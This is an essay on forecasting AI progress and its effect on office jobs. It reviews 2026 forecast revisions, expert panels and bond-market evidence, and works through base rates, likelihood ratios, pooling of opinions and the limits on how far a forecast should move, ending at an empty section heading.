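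An exchange on Second Thoughts shows how much a scenario's grade depends on which measures it includes. In an earlier grading, AI's measured speedup of research was only 17 percent of what the scenario predicted, while revenue was 80 percent of the predicted level. Revenue then rose above the prediction.

METR's report on Anthropic, published on November 5, changed the views of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) much more than any of this had. The report implied a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone, and in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* they calculate that this put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a less than 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before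 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

Their methods give dates more than a year apart. Filtering the old model for runs that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027, while extrapolating what staff say about their own speedup gives mid-2028. All the methods depend heavily on about one year of data.

In August, Lifland had put the chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 at only 10 percent. Suppose that implied 15 percent for the harder milestone by the end of that year. Moving from 15 to 50 percent would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 6. METR had seen evidence that might justify that large a shift, but wrote that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and his colleagues call the report their biggest single source of evidence, but they also drew on others.

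Others revised their views too. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people. It adds that this circle is small and that Christiano and Cotra are married. Many of these people were reacting to the same report, so their revisions are not fully independent evidence.

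Tadepalli (2026) objects in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR studied only whether AI was speeding up AI research. People who expect a slow transition have usually argued that an AI that mastered AI research would still lack data from other fields, and METR's report doesn't address that argument. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments caused much of the speedup. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who reach a similar conclusion about growth in spending and other inputs. If they are right, the recent pace depends on budgets that can't keep growing this fast indefinitely.

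In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives a little under 50 percent odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. He thinks the revisions mostly go in the right direction, but that people should have made them months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their internal pace. That is a fair criticism of forecasters who treated the companies' statements as marketing, but the companies have an interest in appearing to move fast, so waiting for METR to check was not unreasonable.

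### A panel of experts and the bond market

The Forecasting Research Institute now keeps a more systematic record through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which it repeatedly surveys more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry. The institute published the first results in November 2025.

LEAP's experts underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics. Only 23 percent of them expected it to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030, but Epoch AI declared the benchmark's hardest tier saturated in September 2026. The experts also gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each. That happened with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof doesn't make 60 percent a bad forecast, since the experts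 thought such an event likely, but most of them can't have expected it within a year.

The experts also expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of US working hours in 2030, up from about 4 percent in late 2024. That would be a large change in four or five years, but far from the end of office work. It's too early to say how accurate the experts are on questions like this.

Investors make forecasts too, with their own money. In January 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* that the bond market did not expect transformative AI within thirty years. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die. Either belief should push up interest rates. In a standard simplified model, the rate after inflation is

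*r = p + s × g*

where *p* is how much people prefer having money now, *g* is the expected growth in consumption, and *s* is how strongly people want to even out their spending over time. With *p* at 1 percent and *s* at 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives a rate of 3 percent, and growth of 10 percent gives 11 percent. Long-term rates after inflation were below 2 percent when they wrote.

Investors may not have considered the possibility of transformative AI. Those who bet on higher rates might also have to wait years to be proved right, and someone who expects humanity to die would gain little from winning the bet. People who fear for their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down. Low rates also don't rule out a small chance of rapid growth. If investors saw a 10 percent chance of 10 percent growth, the expected rate in the example would rise by only 0.8 points, and many other influences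 on rates could hide a rise that small.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, found that long-term US bond yields fell in the weeks after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. In the standard model, that means investors expected less growth or thought extreme outcomes such as extinction were less likely. It could also mean that AI news made people want to save more. Bond prices are therefore weak evidence about AI. They reflect expectations about growth and survival, so they could stay the same however many mathematical proofs AI produced.

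### Scoring the warnings of February 2026

Ten months after Shumer's essay, its claims about what AI could do have held up better than its claims about jobs.

| Claim | Kind | Standing in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The length of tasks AI can finish doubles every four to seven months | Capability | Still roughly true on tasks a computer can check, unclear on messy work |
| AI can cause massive disruption, possibly by the end of 2026 | Capability | Too vague to score |
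| Other professions go through what software workers have, in one to five years or less | Jobs | Not due until 2031, little sign of it so far |
| AI eliminates half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years (Amodei, cited by Shumer) | Jobs | Not due until 2030, far off so far |

The first claim deserves credit, because Shumer passed on a trend that many readers took for hype, and the trend continued. However, he was relying on METR's work rather than his own.

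The two claims about jobs are harder to grade because a range of one to five years leaves a long time for them to come true. Amodei made his prediction in May 2025, so the early end of his range has already passed with nothing close to that loss. Someone who had spread his probability evenly over the five years should by now think the loss a little less likely overall. A slow start would also fit a forecast in which most of the losses come in the last year or two, so the first ten months are stronger evidence about the short end of Shumer's range than about the long end.

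Shumer expected his experience to carry over to other work, but it has not yet done so. In Hong's test nine months after the essay, much stronger models still fell short of what Epoch expects from an employee.

### Late on capability, early on impact?

These cases suggest that AI tends to gain abilities sooner than forecasters expect, but that the changes it brings arrive later than they expect. The Olympiad, FrontierMath, Cotra's model and the speedup at Anthropic all fit the first part of this pattern. Altman's expectation that GPT-4 would quickly upend the software business and the long wait for AI to replace radiologists fit the second.

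Herbert Simon's forecasts of AI capability were decades too early, and some recent forecasts have also been too early. *AI 2027* predicted that models would score 85 percent on a standard coding test by the end of August 2025, but the best score was about 75 percent. Anthropic has predicted AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave this about a 6 percent chance. Only a few months remain, so Anthropic's forecast will probably also be too early.

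AI companies' revenue, which partly measures AI's impact, has risen faster than *AI 2027* predicted. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the leading companies' revenue at about $20 billion a year, growing about fourfold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion by the end of 2031, close to the size of today's world economy. So either revenue growth will have to slow or the economy will have to change radically.

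Who made the forecasts also explains part of the pattern. Most of the forecasts that predicted capabilities too late come from tournaments, panels and careful models, whose forecasters had reasons to be cautious. Most of the forecasts that predicted impact too early come from executives and essayists, who had reasons to be bold. Perhaps cautious forecasters tend to predict too late and bold ones too early, whatever the subject. Simon's bold forecast about capability was too early, and Anthropic's probably was too, which fits this explanation better than a difference between capability and impact.

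Unresolved forecasts also bias the comparison. If AI eliminates half of entry-level office jobs in 2029, everyone who now expects a small effect will have underestimated how soon AI would have a large impact, but nobody can count that error yet.

A fairer test would ask the same people about both kinds of change at the same time, as LEAP does. Its experts underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. They also forecast that AI will assist with 18 percent of US working hours in 2030. If the actual share is much lower, they will have overestimated how quickly AI would change work.

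## Combining feelings, comparisons and measurements in one forecast

Whether AI takes office jobs depends on what it will be able to do and on how employers respond. Someone who makes a single guess about both can expect the capabilities too late and the employers' response too early without noticing, because the two errors partly cancel. Estimating the two separately and then combining them is safer.

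Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster asks whether official statistics will show at least 25 percent fewer office and administrative jobs in the United States five years later than in December 2026. To answer this question about impact, she first asks one about capability: by the end of 2029, will any AI system on the market complete 80 percent of a fixed set of office tasks to the standard an employer expects of its staff? That leaves firms two years to adopt such a system.

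She takes a starting probability from past cases, adjusts it for measured trends, decides how much weight to give any feeling that transformation is near, and checks whether she has counted anything twice. All the probabilities in her example are illustrative.

### Step 1: Start from past cases

She can't tell which past cases AI office work will resemble, so she uses three reference classes for the capability question.

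| Past cases | Share that came true within three years (illustrative) |
| --- | --- |
| Predictions that a machine would soon do a whole kind of human work | 5% |
| Technologies that worked in demonstrations and might become reliable enough to work unsupervised | 20% |
| Hard AI benchmarks that models might go from mostly failing to mostly passing | 50% |

The simple average of the three is 25 percent. She could also take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 1 to 19, 1 to 4 and 1 to 1, so she multiplies them, takes the cube root because there are three, and converts the result back to a probability:

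*odds = (1/19 × 1/4 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.236*

*probability = 0.236 / 1.236 = 19%*

Which of the two she should use depends on what the numbers mean. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the example of a question about "Cambridge" that could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the probability of a yes is 30 percent for one city and 80 percent for the other, and both readings are equally likely, the overall probability is exactly the simple average, 55 percent, because only one of the readings applies.

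Similarly, the forecaster doesn't know whether AI office work will follow the pattern of the benchmarks or of the failed predictions, so she averages the classes and starts from 25 percent. If she thought the failed predictions were twice as relevant as either of the other classes, she would give them twice the weight and get 20 percent, so her choice of weights matters about as much as her choice of formula.

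The geometric mean of the odds is a better default than the simple average for combining several people's opinions when each person has already considered everything they know, mainly because it has worked well in practice. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, it had an average Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.122 for the simple average (lower is better). *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which describes an AI forecasting system that answers each question five times, also prefers to average in log odds, which is equivalent, but calls this preference "empirical, not formal." If four runs answer about 95 percent and the fifth fails and returns 50 percent, the simple average drops by about 9 points and the log-odds average by only about 4.

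The geometric mean can also be exactly right. Tammet and colleagues describe two forecasters who have independent evidence but overstate it, each reporting odds of 16 to 1 when their own evidence justifies 4 to 1. If they start from even odds, the correct combined odds are 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, which is also the geometric mean of the two reports.

The two formulas differ most when one of the numbers is extreme. If the forecaster's lowest rate were 0.1 percent instead of 5 percent, the simple average would fall only from 25 to 23 percent, but the geometric mean would fall from 19 to 6 percent. A rate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other two rates were. This sensitivity is desirable if the low number comes from someone with inside knowledge, but it is a serious flaw if the number comes from someone who always says that nothing will happen, like the rock in Scott Alexander's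 story.

The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who has heard 1 percent from one expert and 10 percent from another and has no idea which to trust. It favors the simple average, 5.5 percent, over the geometric mean of the odds, 3.2 percent. That seems right if only one expert is sound, as in the Cambridge case, but it is less clear if both are competent and have noticed different things.

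Either kind of pooling mostly protects against bad forecasts. In McAndrew and Reich's surveys of COVID-19 experts, the simple average of the experts' forecasts was more consistently accurate than any individual expert, but it was rarely the most accurate forecast on a given question.

### Step 2: Adjust for measured trends

OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, part of an online forecasting textbook, advises people to change a statistical forecast only when they have important information that it leaves out, and to write down their reasons. The forecaster has such information about how AI agents improved in 2026, which her first two reference classes leave out. Her third, the benchmark class, partly reflects that progress, so she should adjust less than if all three left it out.

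She considers two findings. The share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed unaided doubled between March and October, which counts in favor of the capability arriving by the end of 2029. None of the six models in Hong's test met Epoch AI's standard for employees, but this counts against it only slightly, because models three years away from meeting the standard would also fail today. She guesses that she would see both findings 80 percent of the time if the capability will arrive by then, and 40 percent of the time if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so her odds go from 1:3 to 2:3, and her probability rises from 25 to 40 percent.

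Next she turns to impact. If the capability arrives, she gives a 20 percent chance that office employment will be down by a quarter at the end of 2031. This is fairly low because firms would have only two years to adopt the system, and because call centers, which are among the most exposed workplaces, had lost only about 5 percent of their jobs almost three years after their peak. If the capability doesn't arrive, she gives 3 percent, since weaker AI or a deep recession could also eliminate a lot of jobs. Her forecast is the average of the two cases, weighted by how likely each is:

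*chance of job loss = 0.40 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.03 = 0.098, or about 10%*

She can see which inputs matter by changing one at a time. Starting from the geometric mean of 19 percent would give a forecast of 8 percent instead of 10. Doubling the likelihood ratio for the trends from 2 to 4 would give 13 percent. But raising the chance of large job losses given the capability from 20 percent to 50 percent would give 22 percent, and lowering it to 5 percent would give 4 percent. The forecast therefore depends much more on how employers would react than on how she pools base rates or interprets benchmarks. She would learn more from studying how quickly firms adopted earlier office software than from looking at another chart of AI progress.

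### Step 3: Give the feeling a likelihood ratio

Suppose the forecaster watches a new model finish a week of paperwork in an hour and feels sure that office work is about to change. To use this feeling as evidence, she has to estimate how likely she would be to have it if the job losses were coming by 2031, and how likely if they weren't. If her answers are 90 percent and 50 percent, the likelihood ratio is 90/50, or 1.8. Multiplying her prior odds of 1 to 9 by 1.8 gives 1.8 to 9, or 1 to 5, so her probability rises from 10 percent to about 17 percent.

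The same feeling would justify a different change in someone else:

| Person | Has the feeling if change is near | Has it if change isn't near | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has it at every model release | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |
| The forecaster | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 17% |
| Rarely has it without good reason | 50% | 10% | 5 | 36% |
| Rarely has it at all | 10% | 10% | 1 | 10% |

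Someone who has felt this way at every release since GPT-4 learns nothing from feeling it again, however strongly. A person who rarely has the feeling may learn a lot from it, but only if they would be much more likely to have it when change is near. The person in the last row is just hard to impress, and others can't tell them apart from the person in the row above until a large change comes.

Not having the feeling is also evidence. If the forecaster tries a new model and is unmoved, the ratio is 10/50, or 0.2, and her 10 percent falls to about 2 percent. Being unmoved is weaker evidence for the person in the third row, who is excited less often. The ratio is 50/90, so 10 percent falls only to 6 percent.

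She can estimate her rate of false alarms from her own history, especially if she made notes at each release, though nobody knows yet whether a feeling she had in 2025 was a false alarm about 2031. She has never lived through an AI transformation, so she will always have to guess how often she would have the feeling if one were near.

She also has to decide whether the feeling is evidence about capability or about job losses. She saw a model do paperwork, which bears most directly on capability. If she applies the ratio of 1.8 to capability instead, its probability rises from 40 to 55 percent, and the chance of large job losses rises only from 10 to 12 percent. Applying the ratio directly to job losses, as the table does, assumes that her evening with the model also taught her something about employers.

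### Step 4: Remove double counting

The forecaster then asks what caused the feeling. If the model amazed her by doing the kind of task that agents had been completing more and more often since March, she already counted that progress in Step 2. She now needs to estimate how likely she was to have the feeling given what she already knew about the trend. Almost anyone who followed that trend would be impressed by a demonstration of it, so she might put this at 90 percent if the capability is coming by 2029 and 85 percent if it isn't, which lowers the ratio from 1.8 to 1.06.

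| Calculation | Capability by end of 2029 | Job losses by end of 2031 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past cases only | 25% | 7% |
| Past cases and measured trends | 40% | 10% |
| Feeling counted in full, as evidence about job losses | 40% | 17% |
| Feeling counted in full, as evidence about capability | 55% | 12% |
| Feeling counted only for what the trend leaves out | 41% | 10% |

In the last row, her evening with the model raises the estimated chance of job losses by about a fifth of a percentage point. It would have raised it more if the model had done something the benchmarks don't cover, such as flagging a fraudulent invoice without being asked to check it.

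Suppose ten of her colleagues have the same feeling. If she treated each feeling as separate evidence with a ratio of 1.8, she would multiply the odds by 1.8 ten times, which is a factor of about 357, and her 10 percent would become 97.5 percent. This would be correct only if the ten feelings were independent, meaning that they had no shared influence other than whether change was near. Colleagues who try the same model in the same week do share another influence, so their feelings are far from independent.

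If *n* people's errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of their judgments is as reliable as the average from *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. Ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are therefore equivalent to 10 / 8.2, or about 1.2, independent people. If each person's error has a variance of *s²*, the average of *n* correlated judgments has an error variance of *(s² / n) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)*, while the average of *m* independent judgments has an error variance of *s² / m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the formula.

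A rough way to apply it to the ten colleagues is to raise 1.8 to the power of 1.2, which gives a combined ratio of about 2. This raises the forecaster's 10 percent to 19 percent, compared with 17 percent for one person's feeling. Even 19 percent is too high if the colleagues' feelings come from the trend she has already counted.

The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate, that every pair of people is equally correlated, and that nobody's estimates are too high or too low on average. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows, mainly for normally distributed errors, that the upper bounds on what a group can contribute are often remarkably low. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) shows that the formula for the average's error still holds when some pairs are more correlated than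 others, as long as *r* is the average covariance divided by the average variance. The formula describes numerical estimates, such as the year in which something will happen, so applying it to yes-or-no feelings is only an approximation.

Correlations of 0.8 occur among professional forecasters. Diebold and colleagues studied the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has asked economists for their predictions since 1968. One quarter ahead, the economists' errors had a correlation of about 0.80 for economic growth and 0.58 for inflation. Averaging five economists' forecasts reduced the squared error by 16 percent for growth and 34 percent for inflation, while averaging fifteen reduced it by only 18 and 39 percent. I expect people at one AI company to be at least as correlated as these economists, who work at different banks and universities and get new growth figures every quarter to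 learn from.

*Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, lists similar or higher figures from earlier studies, such as 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 for sports forecasts. These are less useful here because they seem to measure how closely experts' judgments match, rather than how closely their errors match. Two excellent doctors, for example, will agree about most patients because both are right. Broomell and Budescu also modeled the causes of this correlation and found that the main one is overlap in the information itself. When the clues that experts rely on all point the same way, experts who weigh them differently still reach similar answers. A forecast therefore gains more from people with different evidence than from people with different opinions about the same product launch.

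When forecasters' errors are correlated, the spread of their predictions can also considerably understate the uncertainty, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. With a correlation of 0.8, forecasters typically differ from their group's average by less than half as much as they differ from the truth. If ten researchers all name a year between 2028 and 2030, they may agree mainly because they have read the same reports.

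Averaging forecasts can also double count the starting probability, which is more surprising. Suppose two colleagues both began at 10 percent, each learned something the other doesn't know, and each now says 20 percent. Averaging gives 20 percent by either formula. But each colleague's evidence multiplied the odds by 2.25, from 1:9 to 1:4. Someone with both pieces of evidence should multiply the original odds by 2.25 twice, which gives 36 percent. This is higher than either colleague's forecast because each of them knows only half of the evidence.

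If the forecaster multiplied their two odds of 1 to 4 instead, she would get 1 to 16, or about 6 percent. This counts the low starting probability twice. Tammet and colleagues correct for this by dividing the product by the starting odds once. They write that the uncorrected result is too high when the starting probability is 30 percent, but by their own formula it is too low.

A common method in forecasting tournaments has the same weakness. It averages people's log odds and then pushes the result away from 50 percent, which is called extremizing. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) presents a formula for this with a single adjustable parameter and tests it on predictions from more than 1,300 experts. Extremizing has improved tournament scores, probably because each forecaster had some information that the others lacked.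 But it lowers the forecast for an unlikely event even when everyone's new evidence makes the event more likely. With two colleagues at 20 percent and an extremizing factor of 2, it gives the same 6 percent. Before using it, someone forecasting AI would need to know her colleagues' starting probabilities and how much of their evidence they share.

### Does judgment improve a statistical forecast?

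The procedure starts with statistics, which the forecaster then adjusts using judgment. The case for this order goes back to 1954, when the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest study Meehl found. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners seeking parole as 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as whether they had held a job, and added up the points. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. On the whole, the total score predicted outcomes at least as well as two prison psychiatrists did.

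Later reviews support Meehl's conclusion. In the review of 136 studies, experts clearly outperformed statistical methods in only 8. Recht also cites a review of 48 predictions, in which statistical methods did better in 52 percent, accuracy was similar in 38 percent, and experts did better in 10 percent.

Recht thinks this result follows almost automatically from how researchers score predictions. In an example from Meehl, a professor goes to the movies on 90 percent of Fridays. If every Friday looks the same in the data, predicting 90 percent each time gives an average Brier score of 0.09. An expert who randomly says either 80 or 100 percent gets a worse 0.10. The expert can do better than the constant prediction only by noticing something that is not in the data, such as that the professor has a broken leg this Friday. Meehl accepted that experts can notice such things, but he insisted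 on checking how often their exceptions turn out to be right.

Most people who adjust forecasts seem to find too many reasons to override them. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) analyzed about 147,000 sales forecasts from six studies in which company staff had adjusted a computer's figures. The adjustments improved accuracy for only slightly more than half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward ones usually improved it, especially when large. The researchers found little evidence that staff made good use of information the computer lacked. The pattern may not carry over to AI, because company planners have their own reasons for optimism, but a feeling that transformation is near also leads people to adjust upward.

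Human adjustments can still be useful. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a field experiment at a chain that sells spare parts. Merchants who could override the forecasts fed into an inventory system raised profitability by an average of 4.92 percent compared with leaving the system alone. The study also found that accuracy and profit don't always improve together. A merchant may know which shortage would cost the most, even if she can't predict demand better than the system.

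Evidence from forecasting tournaments supports a structured approach as a whole, but doesn't show that each part of it helps. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested a training module over four years of tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. The module took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent compared with no training. It taught other habits besides looking for comparable past cases, so the gain can't all be attributed to base rates.

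In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein advise people to divide a decision into parts, score each part separately, and only then use intuition to form an overall impression. Kahneman had tried something similar in the Israeli army, where he was assigned to replace an interview that predicted almost nothing about how recruits would perform. He had interviewers rate each recruit on six traits, one at a time, and then close their eyes and imagine how good a soldier the recruit would be. This final impression predicted performance about as well as the six ratings combined, and much better than the old interviews had.

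The forecaster can do the same by writing down her base rates and trend adjustments before she tries the new model. Otherwise the feeling may influence every number she chooses. Her excitement might lead her to treat benchmarks as the most relevant past cases and to assume that employers will move quickly. She would then count the feeling a second time in Step 3.

### Objections to the procedure

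Many people will object that the likelihood ratios are invented, so the final percentage looks more precise than it is. The forecaster has no data to support her estimates of 90 and 50 percent. If she thinks the ratio could be anywhere from 1.2 to 4, her 10 percent could rise to between 12 and 31 percent, and she should report that range instead of 17 percent.

Some evidence also suggests that formal updating can make forecasts worse. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested different instructions on AI models. Telling the models to start from a base rate made no clear difference, but telling them to use Bayesian reasoning (updating with likelihood ratios, as in Step 3) worsened their Brier scores by about 0.03. People may respond differently, and a model may do the arithmetic correctly with badly chosen inputs. Still, the result is a reason not to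 assume that using a formula improves a forecast.

Anyone who changes their mind is using a ratio implicitly, so leaving it out doesn't avoid the problem. Someone who goes from 10 to 50 percent after a weekend with a new model has multiplied their odds by nine. They are assuming they would be nine times as likely to feel this excited if the change were coming as they would be if it weren't. Few people who were excited about GPT-4 in 2023 could defend that number. The ratio may be more useful for checking a change of mind than for calculating one.

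Another objection is that people can't always break what they know into parts. The neonatal nurses recognized infections before they could list the signs, and a procedure that accepted only listed reasons would have ignored their judgment. But a likelihood ratio doesn't require reasons, only that the feeling occurs more often when what it suggests is true than when it is false. The nurses' hospitals could check that against blood tests. An engineer could build a similar record by writing down, before each release, which tasks she thinks the model will manage. If she is usually right, her hunches about the next model should get a high ratio on the capability question, but she would still have no record on the jobs question.

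If the final total feels badly wrong, the forecaster should look for what she left out before she overrides it. She may find a fact to add, such as that a large employer she knows has stopped hiring clerks. If she finds nothing, she can still move the number a little and record the change so that she can check later whether such changes improve her forecasts.

The objection I find hardest to answer is that base rates mislead when the process is new. Meehl's results hold when the future resembles the past and there are many similar cases to average over, and neither is clearly true of transformative AI. If AI is starting to speed up its own development, that could be the equivalent of Meehl's broken leg, a new fact that changes the forecast but doesn't appear in data on past cases.

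The procedure can include this possibility as a fourth case. Suppose the forecaster gives a 20 percent chance that none of her three reference classes applies because AI is speeding up its own development, and thinks the capability would then have a 70 percent chance of arriving by 2029. Her starting probability rises from 25 to 34 percent:

*0.80 × 25% + 0.20 × 70% = 34%*

After the same adjustment for trends, the chance of the capability reaches 51 percent, but the chance of large job losses is still about 12 percent. To raise it much further, she would have to believe that the new process also changes how fast employers act, for example because AI-run firms replace slower ones. If she gives the new process 20 percent because of METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in pace, she can't use that finding again as a trend in Step 2.

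## Revising the forecast, and acting before it is settled

The forecaster puts the chance that the United States will lose a quarter of its office jobs by the end of 2031 at about 10 percent. Over the next five years she will try new models, read new employment figures and revise that estimate many times. She can't know what her final estimate will be, but she can work out how much it should change. She may have to act on it long before she learns whether the jobs will be lost.

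### How far a forecast should move

Suppose her forecast is 10 percent today, and an employment report due in the spring will either raise it to 25 percent or lower it to 5 percent. If she gives an increase a one in four chance, the average of the two later forecasts is 0.25 × 25 + 0.75 × 5, or 10 percent, which matches her forecast today. If she thinks the two results are equally likely, the average is 15 percent, and she should raise her forecast to 15 percent now instead of waiting for the report.

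She may still be able to predict the direction of a change. Carlsmith describes someone about to open the newspaper who is 99 percent sure that a candidate has won an election. Her confidence will almost certainly rise by one point, but there is a 1 percent chance that it will fall by 99 points, so the expected change is zero.

The same reasoning limits how often a small probability can become a large one. Take someone at 5 percent who resolves to stop revising if she ever reaches 50 percent, and let *q* be the chance that she gets there. Even if her estimate fell to zero in every other case, her average final estimate would be at least *q* × 50 percent. That average has to equal 5 percent, so *q* can't be more than 10 percent. For any starting probability *p* and any multiple *k*:

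*q × k × p ≤ p, so q ≤ 1/k*

The limit applies in both directions. Someone who is 95 percent sure that a transformation is coming thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it isn't, so she should expect at most a 10 percent chance that her confidence will ever fall to 50 percent.

Carlsmith thinks evidence usually moves people toward the truth, so someone who considers an outcome unlikely should generally expect it to seem even less likely over time. He illustrates an exception with an example from Katja Grace. A woman in a boat thinks there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill her, so her chance of dying is 8 percent. She will probably pass the one-mile point without seeing a sign, which will raise her estimate to 10 percent, even though she will probably survive.

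Someone might give an 80 percent chance that AI will be able to do most office work by 2029, a 20 percent chance of large job losses if it can, and a 3 percent chance of them if it can't. Her overall forecast of large job losses is then about 17 percent, and it should rise to 20 percent if AI gains that ability. If she raises it to 60 percent instead, the new ability alone can't justify the change, because she had already put the chance of large job losses in that case at 20 percent.

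### Alarm at every release

Someone who starts at 5 percent and multiplies her odds by 1.5 each time an impressive model comes out will be at 37 percent after six releases, about 7.5 times where she began. At the start, she should have given herself at most a 13 percent chance of rising that far. If she could have predicted that she would be alarmed all six times, either her 5 percent was too low or her reactions were too strong.

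She can't determine which from the arithmetic. Carlsmith more than doubled his 5 percent estimate soon after he published it in 2021, and he isn't sure he had learned enough to justify the change. He recommends saying "oops" and moving to the better number, since defending an old estimate for the sake of consistency would only prolong the mistake.

There is some evidence that people overreact to this kind of news. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) started 500 people at 50 percent on a question and gave them evidence of 16 different strengths. People moved too far when the evidence should have taken them to less than 60 percent, treating very weak evidence as if it were twice as strong, but not far enough when it should have taken them to 67 percent or more. The switch came at 64 percent, a likelihood ratio of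 about 1.8.

Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern in sports betting and stock index options, where prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was near. A new model in 2027 is usually weak evidence about jobs in 2031, so the forecaster will probably overreact to it. If large employers start closing whole departments in 2030, that will be strong evidence, and she may underreact to it.

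She can also check whether she changes her mind too much overall. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) shows that a consistent forecaster's changes of mind must match, on average, how much she learns. She measures these changes by squaring each change in her probability and adding up the squares. If she starts at probability *p* and eventually learns the answer, the expected total is *p* × (1 − *p*).

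Two coin tosses illustrate this. The chance of two heads starts at 25 percent. If the first coin lands tails, the chance falls to 0 and the total movement is 0.25², or 1/16. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50 percent and then goes to 0 or 100 percent, for a total of 0.25² + 0.5², or 5/16. The average is 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

A forecaster who starts at 10 percent has an expected total of 0.09. If she jumps to 30 percent at every release and later drops back to 10 in a single step, each release adds 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08, and six releases add 0.48. Drifting back in small steps would add less. A consistent forecaster would move that much at most 19 percent of the time, which is reason to suspect inconsistency but doesn't prove it. It would take 23 such releases to bring that limit below 5 percent.

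Augenblick and Rabin applied their measure to more than 3,000 people forecasting world events and found that the forecasts moved about 20 percent more than they should have. People who revised their forecasts a lot on one question tended to do so on others, so overreaction seems to be partly a personal trait that someone could learn to correct for.

The test works on probabilities but not on expected dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that almost any series of changing averages could come from a consistent forecaster who was uncertain enough, and the same seems likely to hold for medians. Kokotajlo's repeated changes to his median date for an Automated Coder may therefore be consistent, even though they look erratic. It would be easier to judge him if he had given the probability of reaching the milestone by the same date each time.

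### What quiet years show

A year in which nothing happens is evidence too. Suppose a forecaster is torn between two views of when some very large change will come. The fast view gives it a 50 percent chance each year, and the slow view gives it 3 percent. She starts with 30 percent on the fast view and 70 percent on the slow one. After one quiet year, her probability for the fast view is

*0.30 × 0.50 / (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.97) = 0.15 / 0.829 = 18%*

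| Quiet years so far | Probability of the fast view | Chance of the change in the next year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% | 17% |
| 1 | 18% | 12% |
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 3 | 6% | 6% |
| 5 | 2% | 4% |

At the start she should expect this decline, because the first year has an 83 percent chance of being quiet. But she can't lower her estimate in advance, because if the change does come in the first year, her probability for the fast view jumps to 88 percent, and the weighted average of the two cases is still 30 percent.

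Quiet years count heavily against a view only if it predicted that they would be eventful. If the fast view instead gave a 5 percent chance in each of the first two years and 50 percent a year after that, two quiet years would lower the probability that it is right only from 30 to 29 percent. Its supporters could rightly say that little had changed, but only if they had stated those chances beforehand. Someone who postpones the high-probability years each time they pass makes the view impossible to test.

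The forecaster also has to decide what counts as a quiet year. 2026 was quiet for total US employment, but it was the most eventful year in living memory for mathematics. A forecaster weighing two views about jobs should use the employment figures, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't make the year eventful for that purpose.

### Should people "chill out" in 2028?

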